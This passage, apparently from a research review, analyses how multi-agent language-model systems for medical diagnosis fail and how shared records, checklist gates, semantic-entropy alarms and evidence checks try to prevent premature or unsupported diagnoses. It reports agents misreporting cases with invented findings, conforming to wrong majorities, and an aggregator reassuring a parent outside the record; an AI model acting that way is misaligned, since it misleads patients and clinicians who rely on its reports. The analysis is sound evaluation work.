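| Repetition of initial views | The discussion adds no new information and corrects nothing | 98.42% |
| Authority bias | The decision-maker relies on an agent's title, or on length and jargon, instead of the facts of the case | 28.76% |
| Unsupported observation | An agent misreports the case, for example by describing a lesion that isn't there | 16.63% |
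| Suppression of a correct minority | A wrong majority overrides an agent that is right | 5.11% |

Repetition is the most common failure, but it is often harmless. If all the agents are right at the start, repeating themselves only wastes time. In the first version of the audit, which covered 3,600 cases, 68.6% of the successes were of this kind. Suppression of a correct minority can happen only when a minority is right and the majority is wrong, so it looks rare by comparison. Nguyen Van and colleagues' figure of 59% to 72% is much higher because they counted only cases where a lone agent had the right answer.

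Authority bias became more common as discussions went on. When one agent synthesised the others' views, the auditor found it in 35.30% of cases in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. This may be because each synthesis feeds into the next, so an opinion accepted because of a specialist's title can later be treated as an established conclusion. But most of these systems stop when the agents agree, so only the more disputed cases reach a third round, and those may have been more prone to authority bias from the start.

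The first version of the audit also tracked the facts needed for a correct diagnosis. Between the agents' initial proposals and the conclusion, HealthcareAgent lost 11.23% of them, MedAgents 48.20% and MAC 62.92%. Much of the loss happened when an agent condensed the others' views. As a result, a reader often couldn't recover the evidence from the conclusion. An omitted fact may still have influenced the conclusion, so these figures don't measure how often the loss caused an error.

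Discussion made little difference to accuracy in the later version. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and language model, a single model averaged 73.7%, and the six systems averaged between 70.2% and 74.3%. Results varied by dataset. All six systems beat the single model with Gemini-3-Flash on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions, but all six did worse than the single model with GPT-5.2 on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts.

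These experiments test how agents reason as a group more than whether they stop questioning a patient too soon. Gu and colleagues, Nguyen Van and colleagues, and *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* all gave the agents the available case material at once, and the agents couldn't ask the patient anything. In a live consultation, false consensus would be more dangerous if the system ended the questioning because the agents agreed.

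### When the agents share a medical record

In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the case of a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive disorder after an infection. Agents playing a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist saw the child in separate appointments, and each appointment added a note to a shared, dated medical record. A laboratory agent released test results only when a specialist ordered the test. Between appointments, the researchers privately asked the agents whether they thought an infection had caused the symptoms. Doctors have disagreed about this explanation for decades.

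The roles strongly influenced how the agents read the evidence. The rheumatologist agent found the explanation plausible from the start, while the neurologist agent was sceptical and kept citing a study as a refutation, although the study did not refute it. The roles also led to gaps in the work-up. When the researchers asked the psychiatrist agent why nobody had ordered a test for streptococcal infection, it replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician."

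Early notes in the record anchored later reasoning, even when new evidence contradicted them. Hiding those notes reduced the effect. Across six appointment orders, with three runs of each, the rheumatologist agent influenced the paediatrician agent's beliefs most when the rheumatologist's appointment came early. Some of that influence may be justified, because an early specialist can order a test whose result later agents see.

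Beliefs also changed without new evidence about the child. The paediatrician agent normally moved from sceptical to neutral over fifteen appointments. When the researchers gave the agents a bulletin saying that the American Academy of Pediatrics had made the syndrome a research focus, the paediatrician ended up believing the explanation. Asking the agent to list ten possible diagnoses before giving its opinion had a similar effect, and it named an infection-related syndrome by the third appointment. Beliefs changed most reliably when a moderator or an instruction in the record made the agent address a contradiction.

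The study used one invented case and one model, GPT-4o. Because the cause is disputed, the study shows what changes the agents' beliefs but can't establish which changes were mistakes. The format of the record may have contributed to the anchoring. Each note began with diagnosis codes, followed by the observations, an assessment and a plan, so the next agent read the previous agent's diagnosis before the findings. A record with separate sections could hide only the diagnosis, whereas hiding a whole note also removes the findings.

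### What a structured record could change

A structured record could plausibly prevent some of these failures, but it would leave others untouched and could spread a few.

| Failure in discussion | Likely effect of a structured record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lost in summaries | Prevents much of it | Findings stay in their fields after agents summarise them |
| Changes of mind without new evidence | Makes them easier to catch | Software can compare dated entries |
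| Authority bias | Prevents some of it | The decision-maker can read findings without specialists' titles |
| Conformity to a wrong majority | Leaves it untouched | Agents can still read and copy each other's diagnoses |
| Gaps in knowledge that all agents share | Leaves them untouched | The record contains only what agents know to ask or enter |
| Anchoring on an early diagnosis | Could spread it | Every later agent reads the same early entry |
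| Unsupported observations | Could spread them | An invented finding looks like any other entry |

The benefits of a shared record depend on its design. Attaching an author to every entry makes errors easier to trace, but it also shows the decision-maker the specialist titles that can bias its decision. Listing contradictions in the record may not resolve them. In the first version of their audit, Gu and colleagues inserted contradictions into the agents' instructions and told the agents to respond to them. The agents had left 66.1% of the contradictions unaddressed at the end of the first round and 31.0% at the end of the third.

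To limit conformity, a shared record needs a rule about what agents may read and when. Each agent could enter its diagnosis before seeing the others, and the record could keep those first answers even if the agents later changed them. Nguyen Van and colleagues' results suggest that this would help clinicians decide which answers to review. They ranked Qwen3-32B's MedQA answers by how strongly the agents agreed and set aside the fifth with the least agreement. The error rate among the rest was 10.2% when they used the votes from before consultation and 15.5% when they used the votes from after it.

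Unsupported observations are harder to deal with, because every entry in a structured record looks equally factual. Suppose an agent entered "pain unrelated to exertion" for the man with burning in his chest, although nobody had asked him about exertion. Every later agent would read the entry as evidence against angina, and a completeness check would count the field as filled.

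## How does a shared record separate evidence from diagnosis?

Aegle, the system that Chen and colleagues built for a patient's first outpatient visit, lets every agent read the shared record but only one change it, and keeps the diagnosis section blank until the questioning is over. Chen and colleagues modelled Aegle on multidisciplinary team meetings, where hospital specialists from different fields discuss one patient. All the agents use the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the cardiologist and surgeon agents differ only in their instructions.

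Most blackboards let every agent write, so two entries can conflict. In the sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the entry with the higher confidence wins. That rule would work badly in a medical system, because a model can be very confident in a wrong diagnosis, as the Qwen models were in MedEVM. In Han and Zhang's system, one agent looks for contradictory messages, and the agents that wrote them discuss the conflict in a private part of the board before each posts a new message. In Aegle, specialists only propose changes, and a separate agent called the aggregator decides what to write.

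### The two halves of the record

Chen and colleagues write the state of the record at turn *t* as

Sₜ = [Fₜ, Pₜ]

where F is the evidence section and P is the diagnosis section. Their instructions to the agents describe eight fields.

| Section | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (F) | Basic information | Age, sex, occupation, main complaint |
| | History of present illness | How the illness began and developed, earlier tests and treatment |
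| | Past medical history | Earlier diseases, operations, allergies, family history |
| | Physical examination | Vital signs and examination findings |
| | Auxiliary examination | Laboratory and imaging results |
| Diagnosis (P) | Preliminary diagnosis | Main and secondary diagnoses |
| | Diagnostic discussion | Reasoning and alternative diagnoses |
| | Treatment plan | Further tests, drugs, lifestyle advice, follow-up |

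Agents use the evidence in F to reach the diagnosis in P, but they may not use a diagnosis to shape the evidence. P is blank while they fill in F, so nothing written in P can affect F. However, a guess that an agent never writes down can still affect F by influencing which questions the agent asks.

The field for test results holds only results the patient already has. Chen and colleagues tell the specialists not to propose tests during the questioning, so Aegle can record a blood test result but can't order a blood test before it gives a diagnosis. It lists any tests it recommends in the treatment plan. In the case study of a man with prostate cancer, the plan included a bone scan and an MRI to look for spread before surgery.

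### One turn of questioning

After each reply from the patient, the orchestrator decides which specialists to activate:

A_sub, ι = π_orch(Hₜ, Fₜ), with A_sub ⊆ A_total

Hₜ is the conversation so far, and A_total is the set of all available specialists. π is a policy, a procedure that turns inputs into a decision, and here it is a language model with a prompt. The orchestrator reads the conversation and the evidence section, then returns a group of specialists, A_sub, and instructions for them, ι. The group can be empty. For a routine matter, such as a missing number, the orchestrator is prompted to suggest the question without activating any specialists.

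Chen and colleagues show the first turn of a consultation about a three-year-old girl with a heart murmur. The orchestrator activates a cardiologist and a paediatrician and tells them to collect a complete history. Each specialist works alone and returns questions for the patient and ΔSₜ⁽ᵃ⁾, the changes that specialist *a* proposes.

Isolation stops specialists from adopting the majority's view within a turn, because they cannot see it. It does less across turns, because once the aggregator accepts a proposal, every specialist reads it in the record at the next turn. Isolation also leads to repetition, which Chen and colleagues list among Aegle's limitations. In the murmur case, both specialists proposed the same entries. Isolation makes no difference when only one specialist is active. Aegle activated an average of 1.42 specialists per round, so more than a quarter of rounds must have had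 one specialist or none.

The aggregator then updates the record:

Sₜ₊₁ = π_write(Sₜ, {ΔSₜ⁽ᵃ⁾ : a ∈ A_sub})

In words, the new record depends on the old record and the proposals of the active specialists. Only after this update does the aggregator write its next message to the patient, uₜ₊₁:

uₜ₊₁ = π_speak(Sₜ₊₁)

Chen and colleagues call this order "write-then-speak". The patient's last answer is already in the record when the aggregator chooses its next question, so it can ask about information the record still lacks.

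In the last equation, the message depends only on the updated record, but the prompts don't match this. Chen and colleagues tell the aggregator to summarise the specialists' suggested questions and put them to the patient, but none of the eight fields holds questions. The aggregator must therefore read the suggestions from outside the record. Even if the equation held exactly, it would limit only what the aggregator reads, and a model that reads only evidence can still infer a diagnosis and tell the patient.

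### The two stages and the freeze

None of the three equations prevents an early diagnosis, because a proposed change could apply to either half of the record. The order of work prevents it. Chen and colleagues divide the consultation into two stages, which amount to two restrictions on the update:

Stage I: Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ, and P is blank

Stage II: Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ

In stage I, the agents question the patient and fill in the evidence section, F, until every mandatory field has an entry or the patient has said that the information is unavailable. Aegle then freezes F so no agent can change it, and moves to stage II. The orchestrator asks specialists for a diagnosis and a plan based on the frozen evidence. The specialists again work separately and may not question the patient. The aggregator combines their opinions, resolves the inconsistencies and fills in P.

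The separate diagnoses in stage II are a sensible response to the conformity described in the previous section, since no specialist reads another's diagnosis before giving its own. But the aggregator sees which specialist holds which opinion, so it could still defer to a specialist's title. The record also has no field for the specialists' original diagnoses, so a minority opinion stays in the record only if the aggregator mentions it in the diagnostic discussion.

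Chen and colleagues write that diagnosis may begin only after "evidence stabilization". The phrase suggests that new answers have stopped changing the clinical picture, but the condition they give is completeness, which a field can reach very early. In the murmur case, the basic information and the history of present illness both had entries after the mother's first reply. Chen and colleagues don't say which fields are mandatory or how much text a field needs. They tell specialists to say when they have no more questions, but they don't explain whether a specialist who still has questions can keep stage I open.

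Missing information can enter the record as a negative finding. In the experiments, a simulated patient answered from a hidden case description. Chen and colleagues told it that it could reply "I'm not sure," "I didn't notice," or "I don't have that issue" if the case contained nothing on a point. The first two replies indicate that the information is missing, but the third means that the symptom is absent. An aggregator that accurately records the third reply therefore adds a negative finding that the case doesn't support.

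### A worked consultation

Suppose a 31-year-old woman contacts Aegle about belly pain. This example has four turns of questioning, fewer than the nine or ten that Aegle's consultations averaged in tests. The table shows what each step adds to the record, while earlier entries stay in place.

| Step | Added to the record | Still blank | Example of an entry not yet allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Basic information: woman, 31, shop assistant, abdominal pain. Present illness: pain low in the belly since yesterday evening | Past history, examination, tests, diagnosis section | "Appendicitis" under preliminary diagnosis |
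| Turn 2 | Present illness: steady pain at the lower right, worse on walking, with nausea and no appetite | Past history, examination, tests, diagnosis section | "Typical of appendicitis" under present illness |
| Turn 3 | Past history: chlamydia infection treated at 24, no operations, no known allergies | Examination, tests, diagnosis section | "Old infection, not relevant" under past history |
| Turn 4 | Examination: 37.6 °C and tender at the lower right, measured at a walk-in clinic today. Tests: none done | Diagnosis section | "Needs an ultrasound scan" under treatment plan |
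| Freeze | Nothing | Diagnosis section | Any new finding |
| Stage II | Preliminary diagnosis, diagnostic discussion, treatment plan | Nothing | Any new finding |

After the first reply, the orchestrator activates two agents, a gastroenterologist and a general surgeon. Both suggest asking exactly where the pain is, and the surgeon adds a question about whether walking makes it worse. The aggregator merges their suggestions into one message in plain language.

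The woman's second reply suggests appendicitis, and the surgeon proposes adding "typical of appendicitis" to the history. Under Aegle's rules, the aggregator should keep the location of the pain, the nausea and the loss of appetite, but leave out the surgeon's interpretation.

In the third turn, the orchestrator needs no specialist. It suggests a standard question about past illnesses, operations and allergies, and the woman mentions the chlamydia infection. In the fourth turn, she reports what the clinic found and says nobody has done any tests. "None done" counts as an entry, so all five evidence fields are now filled and Aegle freezes the evidence.

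In stage II, the orchestrator calls on the surgeon and the gastroenterologist again and adds a gynaecologist. The first two diagnose appendicitis. The gynaecologist identifies the old infection as a risk factor for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can cause fatal bleeding. It would help to know whether the woman's period is late, but no agent asked in stage I and none may ask now. The gynaecologist can only propose ectopic pregnancy as an alternative and request an urgent pregnancy test. If the aggregator accepts both, the final record gives appendicitis as the preliminary diagnosis, ectopic pregnancy as an alternative still to be ruled out, and a pregnancy test and an ultrasound scan as the next steps.

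The shared record helped here by preserving a detail that meant little to the agents who first read it, so that an agent with different instructions could use it later. But the result depended on the orchestrator's decision to add a gynaecologist. With only the original two specialists, Aegle might have produced a complete record with a recommendation for surgery and no mention of pregnancy. A gynaecologist in stage I could have asked about the patient's period and settled the order of the diagnoses sooner.

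While Aegle is working on the diagnosis, the woman might also remember that her period is two weeks late. Chen and colleagues describe no way to reopen the evidence section, so the most important fact in the case would be left out of the record.

### What the software enforces and what the prompts request

Aegle enforces some of its rules in software and relies on prompts for the others. Chen and colleagues publish their prompts, so readers can tell how most of the rules are enforced.

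| Rule | How Aegle applies it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning comes before diagnosis | Software | A program with two states gives the agents different instructions in each stage |
| Specialists can't see one another's proposals within a turn | Software | The specialists run in parallel, without access to one another's output |
| The evidence doesn't change after the freeze | Probably software | Chen and colleagues describe the freeze but not the mechanism |
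| Stage I ends when the mandatory fields are full | Unclear | The check could be a few lines of code or an agent's judgement |
| Stage I is for recording information, not for planning tests or treatment | Prompt | The specialists' instructions limit them to recording and refining information |
| Specialists ask nothing in stage II | Prompt | Their instructions are to enter "N/A" where questions would go |
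| The orchestrator doesn't diagnose | Prompt | Its instructions limit it to coordination |

Software could easily enforce some of the rules that now depend on prompts. For example, it could discard anything a specialist enters as a question in stage II. Each proposed change also names its target field, as in the sample instruction "Write 'chest pain for 2 hours' into `history_of_present_illness`". Software could therefore reject changes to the wrong half of the record by checking the field name against a list of the fields open in the current stage.

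The same program would accept "typical of appendicitis" as an entry in the history of present illness, because the field is open and only the content is wrong. Software can use field names to identify where an agent is writing, but someone has to read the entry to know whether it is a finding or an opinion. Chen and colleagues leave that distinction to the models. For the physical examination, for instance, they instruct the models to describe findings objectively and avoid subjective judgements. They don't describe any check on whether the agents comply.

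Aegle's output format also seems to depend at least partly on prompts that require each agent to reply strictly in JSON, a text format with labelled slots. By contrast, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* fixes the structure of its SOAP notes with constrained decoding, in which software limits the model's choice of each next piece of text to what fits the required structure. The model can't omit or invent a heading, but it can still put an opinion under a heading meant for findings.

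### How a diagnosis can enter early

Choosing specialists already involves a guess about the diagnosis. An orchestrator that sends a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist has judged that the heart might be the cause. The orchestrator's prompt prohibits diagnosis, yet it also includes an instruction to activate specialists when a case requires "differential diagnosis", which means weighing the possible causes.

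This guess is much weaker than a diagnosis, and the orchestrator can revise it after every reply. Chen and colleagues argue that activating specialists only when the evidence warrants it avoids involving them too early. In their example, a patient has severe chest pain, occasional reflux and mild backache, and the orchestrator calls a different specialist for each symptom. That works when the patient names the relevant symptoms. The man whose chest burns after dinner reports one symptom and a history of reflux, and an orchestrator could reasonably send him to a gastroenterologist alone. If the gastroenterologist doesn't ask about exertion, the record will fill up with answers about food. The questions would then have followed an assumed diagnosis from the start, even though the diagnosis section was still blank.

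The orchestrator can also pass its guess directly to the specialists in its instructions, which are free text and not part of the record. If it wrote "suspected appendicitis, please confirm", every active specialist would start from the same idea. Their answers would then look more independent than they were, and a reader couldn't tell this from the finished record.

Earlier diagnoses enter the record as evidence, because a patient's history includes what other doctors concluded. In Chen and colleagues' case study of a 73-year-old man, the first line of the evidence section in the hospital's own note records that his prostate cancer had been confirmed two months earlier. That entry belongs there, since a biopsy supported it. But the case is a poor illustration of how Aegle avoids premature diagnosis, because the diagnosis was known before the consultation began. Aegle has no separate mark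 for earlier diagnoses with little support. "Acid reflux", from a doctor who never investigated it, would go into the same field as a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, and after the freeze, agents could express doubt about it only in the diagnosis section.

The aggregator can also give the patient an opinion that isn't in the record. In its first reply to the mother of the girl with the murmur, it told her to "rest assured", because most murmurs found in children are harmless. It said this before asking for the results of the girl's recent heart scan, while the diagnosis section was still blank. A reassured parent may also describe symptoms differently or leave some out, which would affect the evidence.

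Freezing the record can't prevent this, because the opinion was never in the record. A system would have to check the messages as well. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* does so with a guardrail agent, which reads every reply before the patient does and can remove individualized medical advice, including any diagnosis. The guardrail is a language model, so it can make mistakes. It would probably catch "your daughter's murmur is harmless", but it might let the aggregator's sentence through because that sentence was about children in general.

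## Can a completed checklist decide when diagnosis may begin?

Software can hold back a diagnosis until a checklist is complete. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*. The gate made an agent cover far more of the required topics, but did not by itself make the diagnoses more accurate. The system has an exact checklist and an exact rule for when diagnosis may begin, whereas Chen and colleagues don't specify Aegle's mandatory fields.

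### A gate made of eight true-or-false values

The list is OLDCARTS, a mnemonic that clinicians use to describe a symptom: onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or alleviating factors, radiation (whether it spreads), timing and severity. For each field, a program keeps a value *V* that starts at 0 (false) and changes to 1 (true) when an agent asks about that field. The completeness score is the sum

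σ = V₁ + V₂ + … + V₈

and the gate opens when σ = 8.

An agent acting as a triage nurse interviews the patient. At each turn it either asks a question, tagged with the name of a field, or announces that it is ready for diagnosis. When it asks a question, the program sets the tagged field to true and then fetches the patient's reply. When it announces that it is ready, the program checks σ, the number of fields set to true. If σ is below 8, the program blocks the handoff and adds a message to the conversation listing the missing fields, so the nurse agent sees them at its next turn.

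Here is how the interview might go for the man with burning in his chest.

| Turn | What the nurse agent does | What the program does | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks when the burning began | Marks onset | 1 |
| 2 | Asks where he feels it | Marks location | 2 |
| 3 | Announces that it is ready for diagnosis | Refuses and lists six missing fields | 2 |
| 4 | Asks what makes it better or worse | Marks aggravating or alleviating factors | 3 |
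| 5–9 | Asks about duration, character, radiation, timing and severity | Marks one field per turn | 8 |
| 10 | Announces again that it is ready | Starts the diagnosis | 8 |

Suppose that at turn 4 the man correctly says a big dinner makes it worse, but he hasn't thought about the hill. OLDCARTS is better than the form he filled in earlier because it includes a question about triggers. But his answer has already set that field to true, so the gate gives the agent no reason to ask about exertion.

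The field was already true before the patient answered. It would have stayed true if he had said "I'm not sure" or replied about something else. A score of 8 therefore means only that the agent raised eight topics, not that the record is complete. The agent also tags its own questions, so a wrong tag fills the wrong field. A better tracker would update a field only after the reply and record whether the patient had answered or didn't know.

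The gate also has a time limit, so diagnosis begins after 15 turns whatever the score. Many interviews reached this limit, although the quickest complete interview takes only nine turns (eight questions and an announcement). Each of those that ran out must have used at least eight turns without filling a new field, on refused handoffs, repeated topics or questions without a readable tag.

### Measuring disagreement between five diagnoses

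The system's other safeguard looks for diagnoses that change from one attempt to the next. Five copies of a diagnostician agent read the finished interview separately, and each lists possible diagnoses. They run at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness to a model's output. A smaller language model then groups labels with the same meaning, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", by checking that each implies the other. From the groups, the system calculates semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

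H = −(1 / log₂|C|) × Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here |C| is the number of groups and pⱼ is the share of all labels in group *j*. H is 0 when every label falls in one group and 1 when the labels are spread evenly over several. If four copies answer "reflux" and one answers "angina", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and

H = (0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322) / log₂ 2 = 0.72

Srivastava and colleagues set the warning threshold for H at 0.5. When H exceeds 0.5, the system attaches a warning to the final report, which another copy of the diagnostician writes at a temperature of 0. A safety supervisor agent then approves the report or returns it for revision. The designers intend the supervisor to treat the warning as background and reject reports only on clinical safety grounds, so a high H alone cannot block a diagnosis.

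Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, showed that this entropy measure can predict errors. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, it had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. They collected one answer per attempt and split longer texts into single claims before testing them. Srivastava and colleagues instead pool whole lists of diagnoses, which makes the formula give strange results.

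| What the five copies answer | Groups | H |
|---|---|---|
| All say reflux | 1 | 0 |
| Four say reflux, one says angina | 2 | 0.72 |
| Three say reflux, two say angina | 2 | 0.97 |
| All list reflux, angina and oesophageal spasm | 3 | 1.00 |

In the last row the copies agree completely, yet H is at its maximum because their labels are spread evenly over three groups. If every list contains three different diagnoses, H can't fall below about 0.84, however well the lists agree. Mean H in the experiment was 0.93. Since H can't exceed 1, at least 129 of the 150 cases must have been above the alarm threshold. With that many warnings, a supervisor can't use them to identify which cases need attention.

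A corrected formula would still miss the error in the chest-pain case. All five copies read the same interview, which doesn't mention the hill, so they would probably all answer "reflux" and H would be 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five attempts barely separated right from wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, with an AUC (the same measure) of 0.58.

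Withholding answers with high semantic entropy, meaning those that vary widely in meaning when the question is repeated, can raise accuracy. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images 15 times each and rejected the questions whose answers varied too much. Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. Of the 125 questions about abnormalities, which were the most like diagnosis, only 11 remained, and GPT-4o got 4 of them right.

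### The experiment on 150 cases

Srivastava and colleagues turned 150 MedQA questions into simulated patients and ran the agents on Llama 3.1 70B. An LLM judge marked a case correct if the right answer matched any label on the diagnostician's list. When there were five lists, a match on any of them counted.

| Condition | Mean fields covered, of 8 | Cases correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, one sample | 2.4 | 57 | 38.0% |
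| Gate, one sample | 6.4 | 49 | 32.7% |
| Gate, five samples | 6.7 | 74 | 49.3% |

The gate clearly changed the interviews, though perhaps by less than the scores suggest. The program counted only tagged questions, and when it refused a handoff, its message also reminded the agent how to write the tags. An agent without a gate got no reminders, so it may have asked about some fields without getting credit.

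With one sample, the agent diagnosed eight fewer cases correctly with the gate than without it. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that the gate does harm. But there is no sign of a benefit either, even though the agent covered more than twice as many fields with the gate. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the agent can't make good use of a longer history in a single diagnosis, and that the gate works only when combined with the five samples.

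A simpler explanation for the jump to 49.3% is that five lists have more chances than one to include the right disease. If a model has a 20% chance of naming the right disease on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real attempts by one model tend to repeat each other, so the actual gain is smaller. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of score, called pass@k, and warns that flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer by chance over many attempts.

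This rule does not penalize wrong labels. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) also pools repeated lists of diagnoses, but it reports both the share of submitted diagnoses that are in the reference list and how many of the reference diagnoses the model found. Another option would be to treat the most common of the five answers as the system's single answer, as in Nguyen Van and colleagues' comparison.

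Semantic entropy can't have caused the improvement. The researchers switched off the safety supervisor for the experiment, and the system never withheld or revised an answer because its semantic entropy was high. They also didn't test five samples without the gate, so the whole gain of 11.3 percentage points over the baseline could come from the extra samples rather than the gate.

A patient using the full system would receive one report, written at a temperature of 0 after a gated interview, and would not see the pooled lists. The closest match in the experiment is the condition that scored 32.7%, though in the full system the agent writing the report also sees the five samples' labels.

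All three scores may also be too low because the researchers kept exam questions that asked for the "best next step". The right answer to these questions is often a test or treatment, which would never appear on a list of diagnoses.

Srivastava and colleagues also report that interviews covering more fields had lower entropy. The correlation was −0.181, so completeness accounts for about 3% of the variation in entropy. It was close to zero in the first 50 cases they report and −0.27 with 100. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a vague complaint could make the fields harder to fill and the diagnoses more varied, with neither causing the other. They do not report whether cases with lower entropy were diagnosed correctly more often, which would test the alarm directly.

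### Why a fuller record may not help

Other experiments also found that covering more topics does not reliably lead to the right diagnosis. In *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models interviewed simulated patients whose records had 24 fields. Kimi-K2.5 obtained only 14% of the available information but had the highest accuracy, 42%. HuatuoGPT obtained the most information, 37%, but its accuracy was 36%. Across all the models, the correlation between coverage and accuracy works out to about −0.14, which is close to zero. On 60 difficult cases, resident physicians were right 48% of the time after an average of about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% after twelve.

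Comparing different models can hide the benefit of a better interview, because a model with more medical knowledge may need fewer answers. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the same models transcripts of better interviews. Its 1,000 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the model starts with a one-sentence referral and has to ask for everything else. Llama 4 Scout diagnosed 23.6% of cases at least partly correctly from its own interviews and 48.0% from those of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer. Some of that gain may come from GLM's written readings of the medical images, which the transcripts included.

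More evidence can help a great deal if it is the right evidence. Ravenda and colleagues found that interviews ending in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those ending in a right one, and for most models they were slightly longer. They conclude that how well questions distinguish between diagnoses matters, rather than how many are asked. Quantity may still matter, since GLM ordered many more tests than any other model. Braitsch and colleagues found that models with more information scored higher, which is also consistent with the value of the right evidence, because their blood-cancer cases depended on specific genetic results.

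If the program removed the turn limit and waited for replies, a checklist gate could prevent diagnosis from beginning until the agent had asked about all eight topics. A clinician could also see which topics the patient hadn't been able to answer questions about. Without such a gate, the nurse agent registered fewer than three topics. But a completed checklist doesn't establish whether the answers distinguish reflux from angina. That would require a gate that tests whether the answers are sufficient for diagnosis.

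A full checklist is more suitable as a minimum than as a signal to stop. The program in *DiagLink* (2026), for example, completes two templates, draws up a preliminary list of diagnoses, and then asks targeted questions until it meets a separate stopping criterion. A prompt in *ProbMedTOD* (2026) requires between 5 and 60 questions and tells the model to ask only those that could materially affect the diagnosis. Software can easily enforce the two limits, but the model has to decide whether another question matters.

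### Complaints that the eight fields fit badly

OLDCARTS works best for pain and other symptoms with a definite location in the body. Even then, it describes the symptom but leaves out most of the patient's history. The woman with pain in her lower right belly could answer all eight questions without mentioning her late period or past chlamydia infection. *A primary care approach to abdominal pain in adults* presents a similar mnemonic, PQRST, for assessing pain, and adds past illnesses, medicines, allergies, and family and social history.

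Clinicians also disagree about what the letters mean. In *Seven cardinal questions for the patient with ear, nose or throat complaints*, R stands for relieving factors instead of radiation, and the list includes associated factors. Srivastava and colleagues' version has no field for accompanying symptoms, so the agent would learn about the woman's nausea and loss of appetite only if she volunteered them or it asked an extra question.

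OLDCARTS fits dizziness less well. Doctors have traditionally asked what kind of dizziness a patient has, such as spinning or faintness, which is the question under "character". Tarnutzer, Koohi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient*, call relying on the answer an error. In one study they review, more than half of patients couldn't reliably pick the type that matched their experience, and the type doesn't reliably predict the cause. They recommend asking about timing and triggers, which OLDCARTS covers. But it has no field for a recent neck injury, risk factors for stroke, new hearing loss or the eye-movement examination that helps to identify a stroke. Emergency departments miss roughly 35% of strokes at the back of the brain that cause acute dizziness, so a full checklist could give false reassurance.

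Some fields make little sense for dizziness, tiredness or fever. The gate has no value for "not applicable", so the nurse agent must use one of its 15 turns to ask whether the patient's tiredness spreads anywhere. *Note2Chat* (2026) gives its doctor agent a similar list, which includes accompanying symptoms, but tells it to ask about each item only "when clinically relevant". A program could instead use a different checklist for each kind of complaint. Someone would then have to classify the complaint before the interview began, and a man whose heart trouble feels like heartburn might get the heartburn checklist.

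## Can a system check the evidence for a diagnosis before releasing it?

Checking whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis requires interpreting the findings, which a program can't do by counting filled fields. Feng and colleagues, who built the MedEVM benchmark, use a second call to the language model for this check in their system, EVD-Harness. The system releases a diagnosis only if the second call accepts it and quotes the patient's record exactly. All five models they tested became more accurate, by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points, but the second call generally contributed less than a library of findings that distinguish similar diseases.

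### What waiting can achieve

Feng and colleagues first measured how much models would gain if they could never diagnose too early. Their experimental rule, Natural Gate, blocks any diagnosis before the sufficiency boundary *t\**, the first turn at which only the correct diagnosis remains possible. For each of nine models, they reran from the start every case that the model had diagnosed before *t\**. Whenever the model tried to diagnose before *t\**, the program kept the attempt out of the conversation history and delivered the next finding. From *t\** on, the model could diagnose or keep waiting.

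Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 19.4% to 67.8% on 825 cases. Waiting also made some correct diagnoses wrong, but only in 1.9% to 6.2% of cases. Feng and colleagues chose the cases by when the model had answered, whether or not it was right, so the gain doesn't come just from retrying wrong answers. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3-8B gained 44.9 points and Kimi-K2.6 only 5.3, because Kimi-K2.6 had answered far fewer cases early.

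No clinic could use Natural Gate, because it requires *t\** in advance. The models that marked the boundary were given the whole case. During a consultation, a system can't determine which finding will settle the diagnosis, or whether that finding has already appeared.

A system also can't simply collect as much evidence as possible. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, built a test from the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. Their agent was wrong in 28.3% of cases when it diagnosed from the initial history and in 34.3% when it had to go through the full set of tests first. The agent ran on a small model, and the tests it ordered later were more likely to have no recorded result, which may have affected these error rates. Even so, the experiment suggests that Natural Gate helped because it waited for the right finding, and that delay alone would have helped less.

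### How EVD-Harness decides

EVD-Harness starts with a library that Feng and colleagues call the Contrastive Diagnostic Wiki. A language model builds it by reading published case reports and noting which diseases the doctors found hard to tell apart, what those diseases have in common, and which finding separated them. The researchers excluded the reports behind MedEVM and other benchmarks. The library stays fixed during testing.

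The system then repeats these steps each time a new finding arrives:

1. The evidence ledger adds the finding to the patient's record as a numbered entry.
2. The system looks up library pages on the candidate diagnoses and the findings that distinguish them. It labels these pages as reference knowledge, so that the model doesn't confuse them with facts about the patient.
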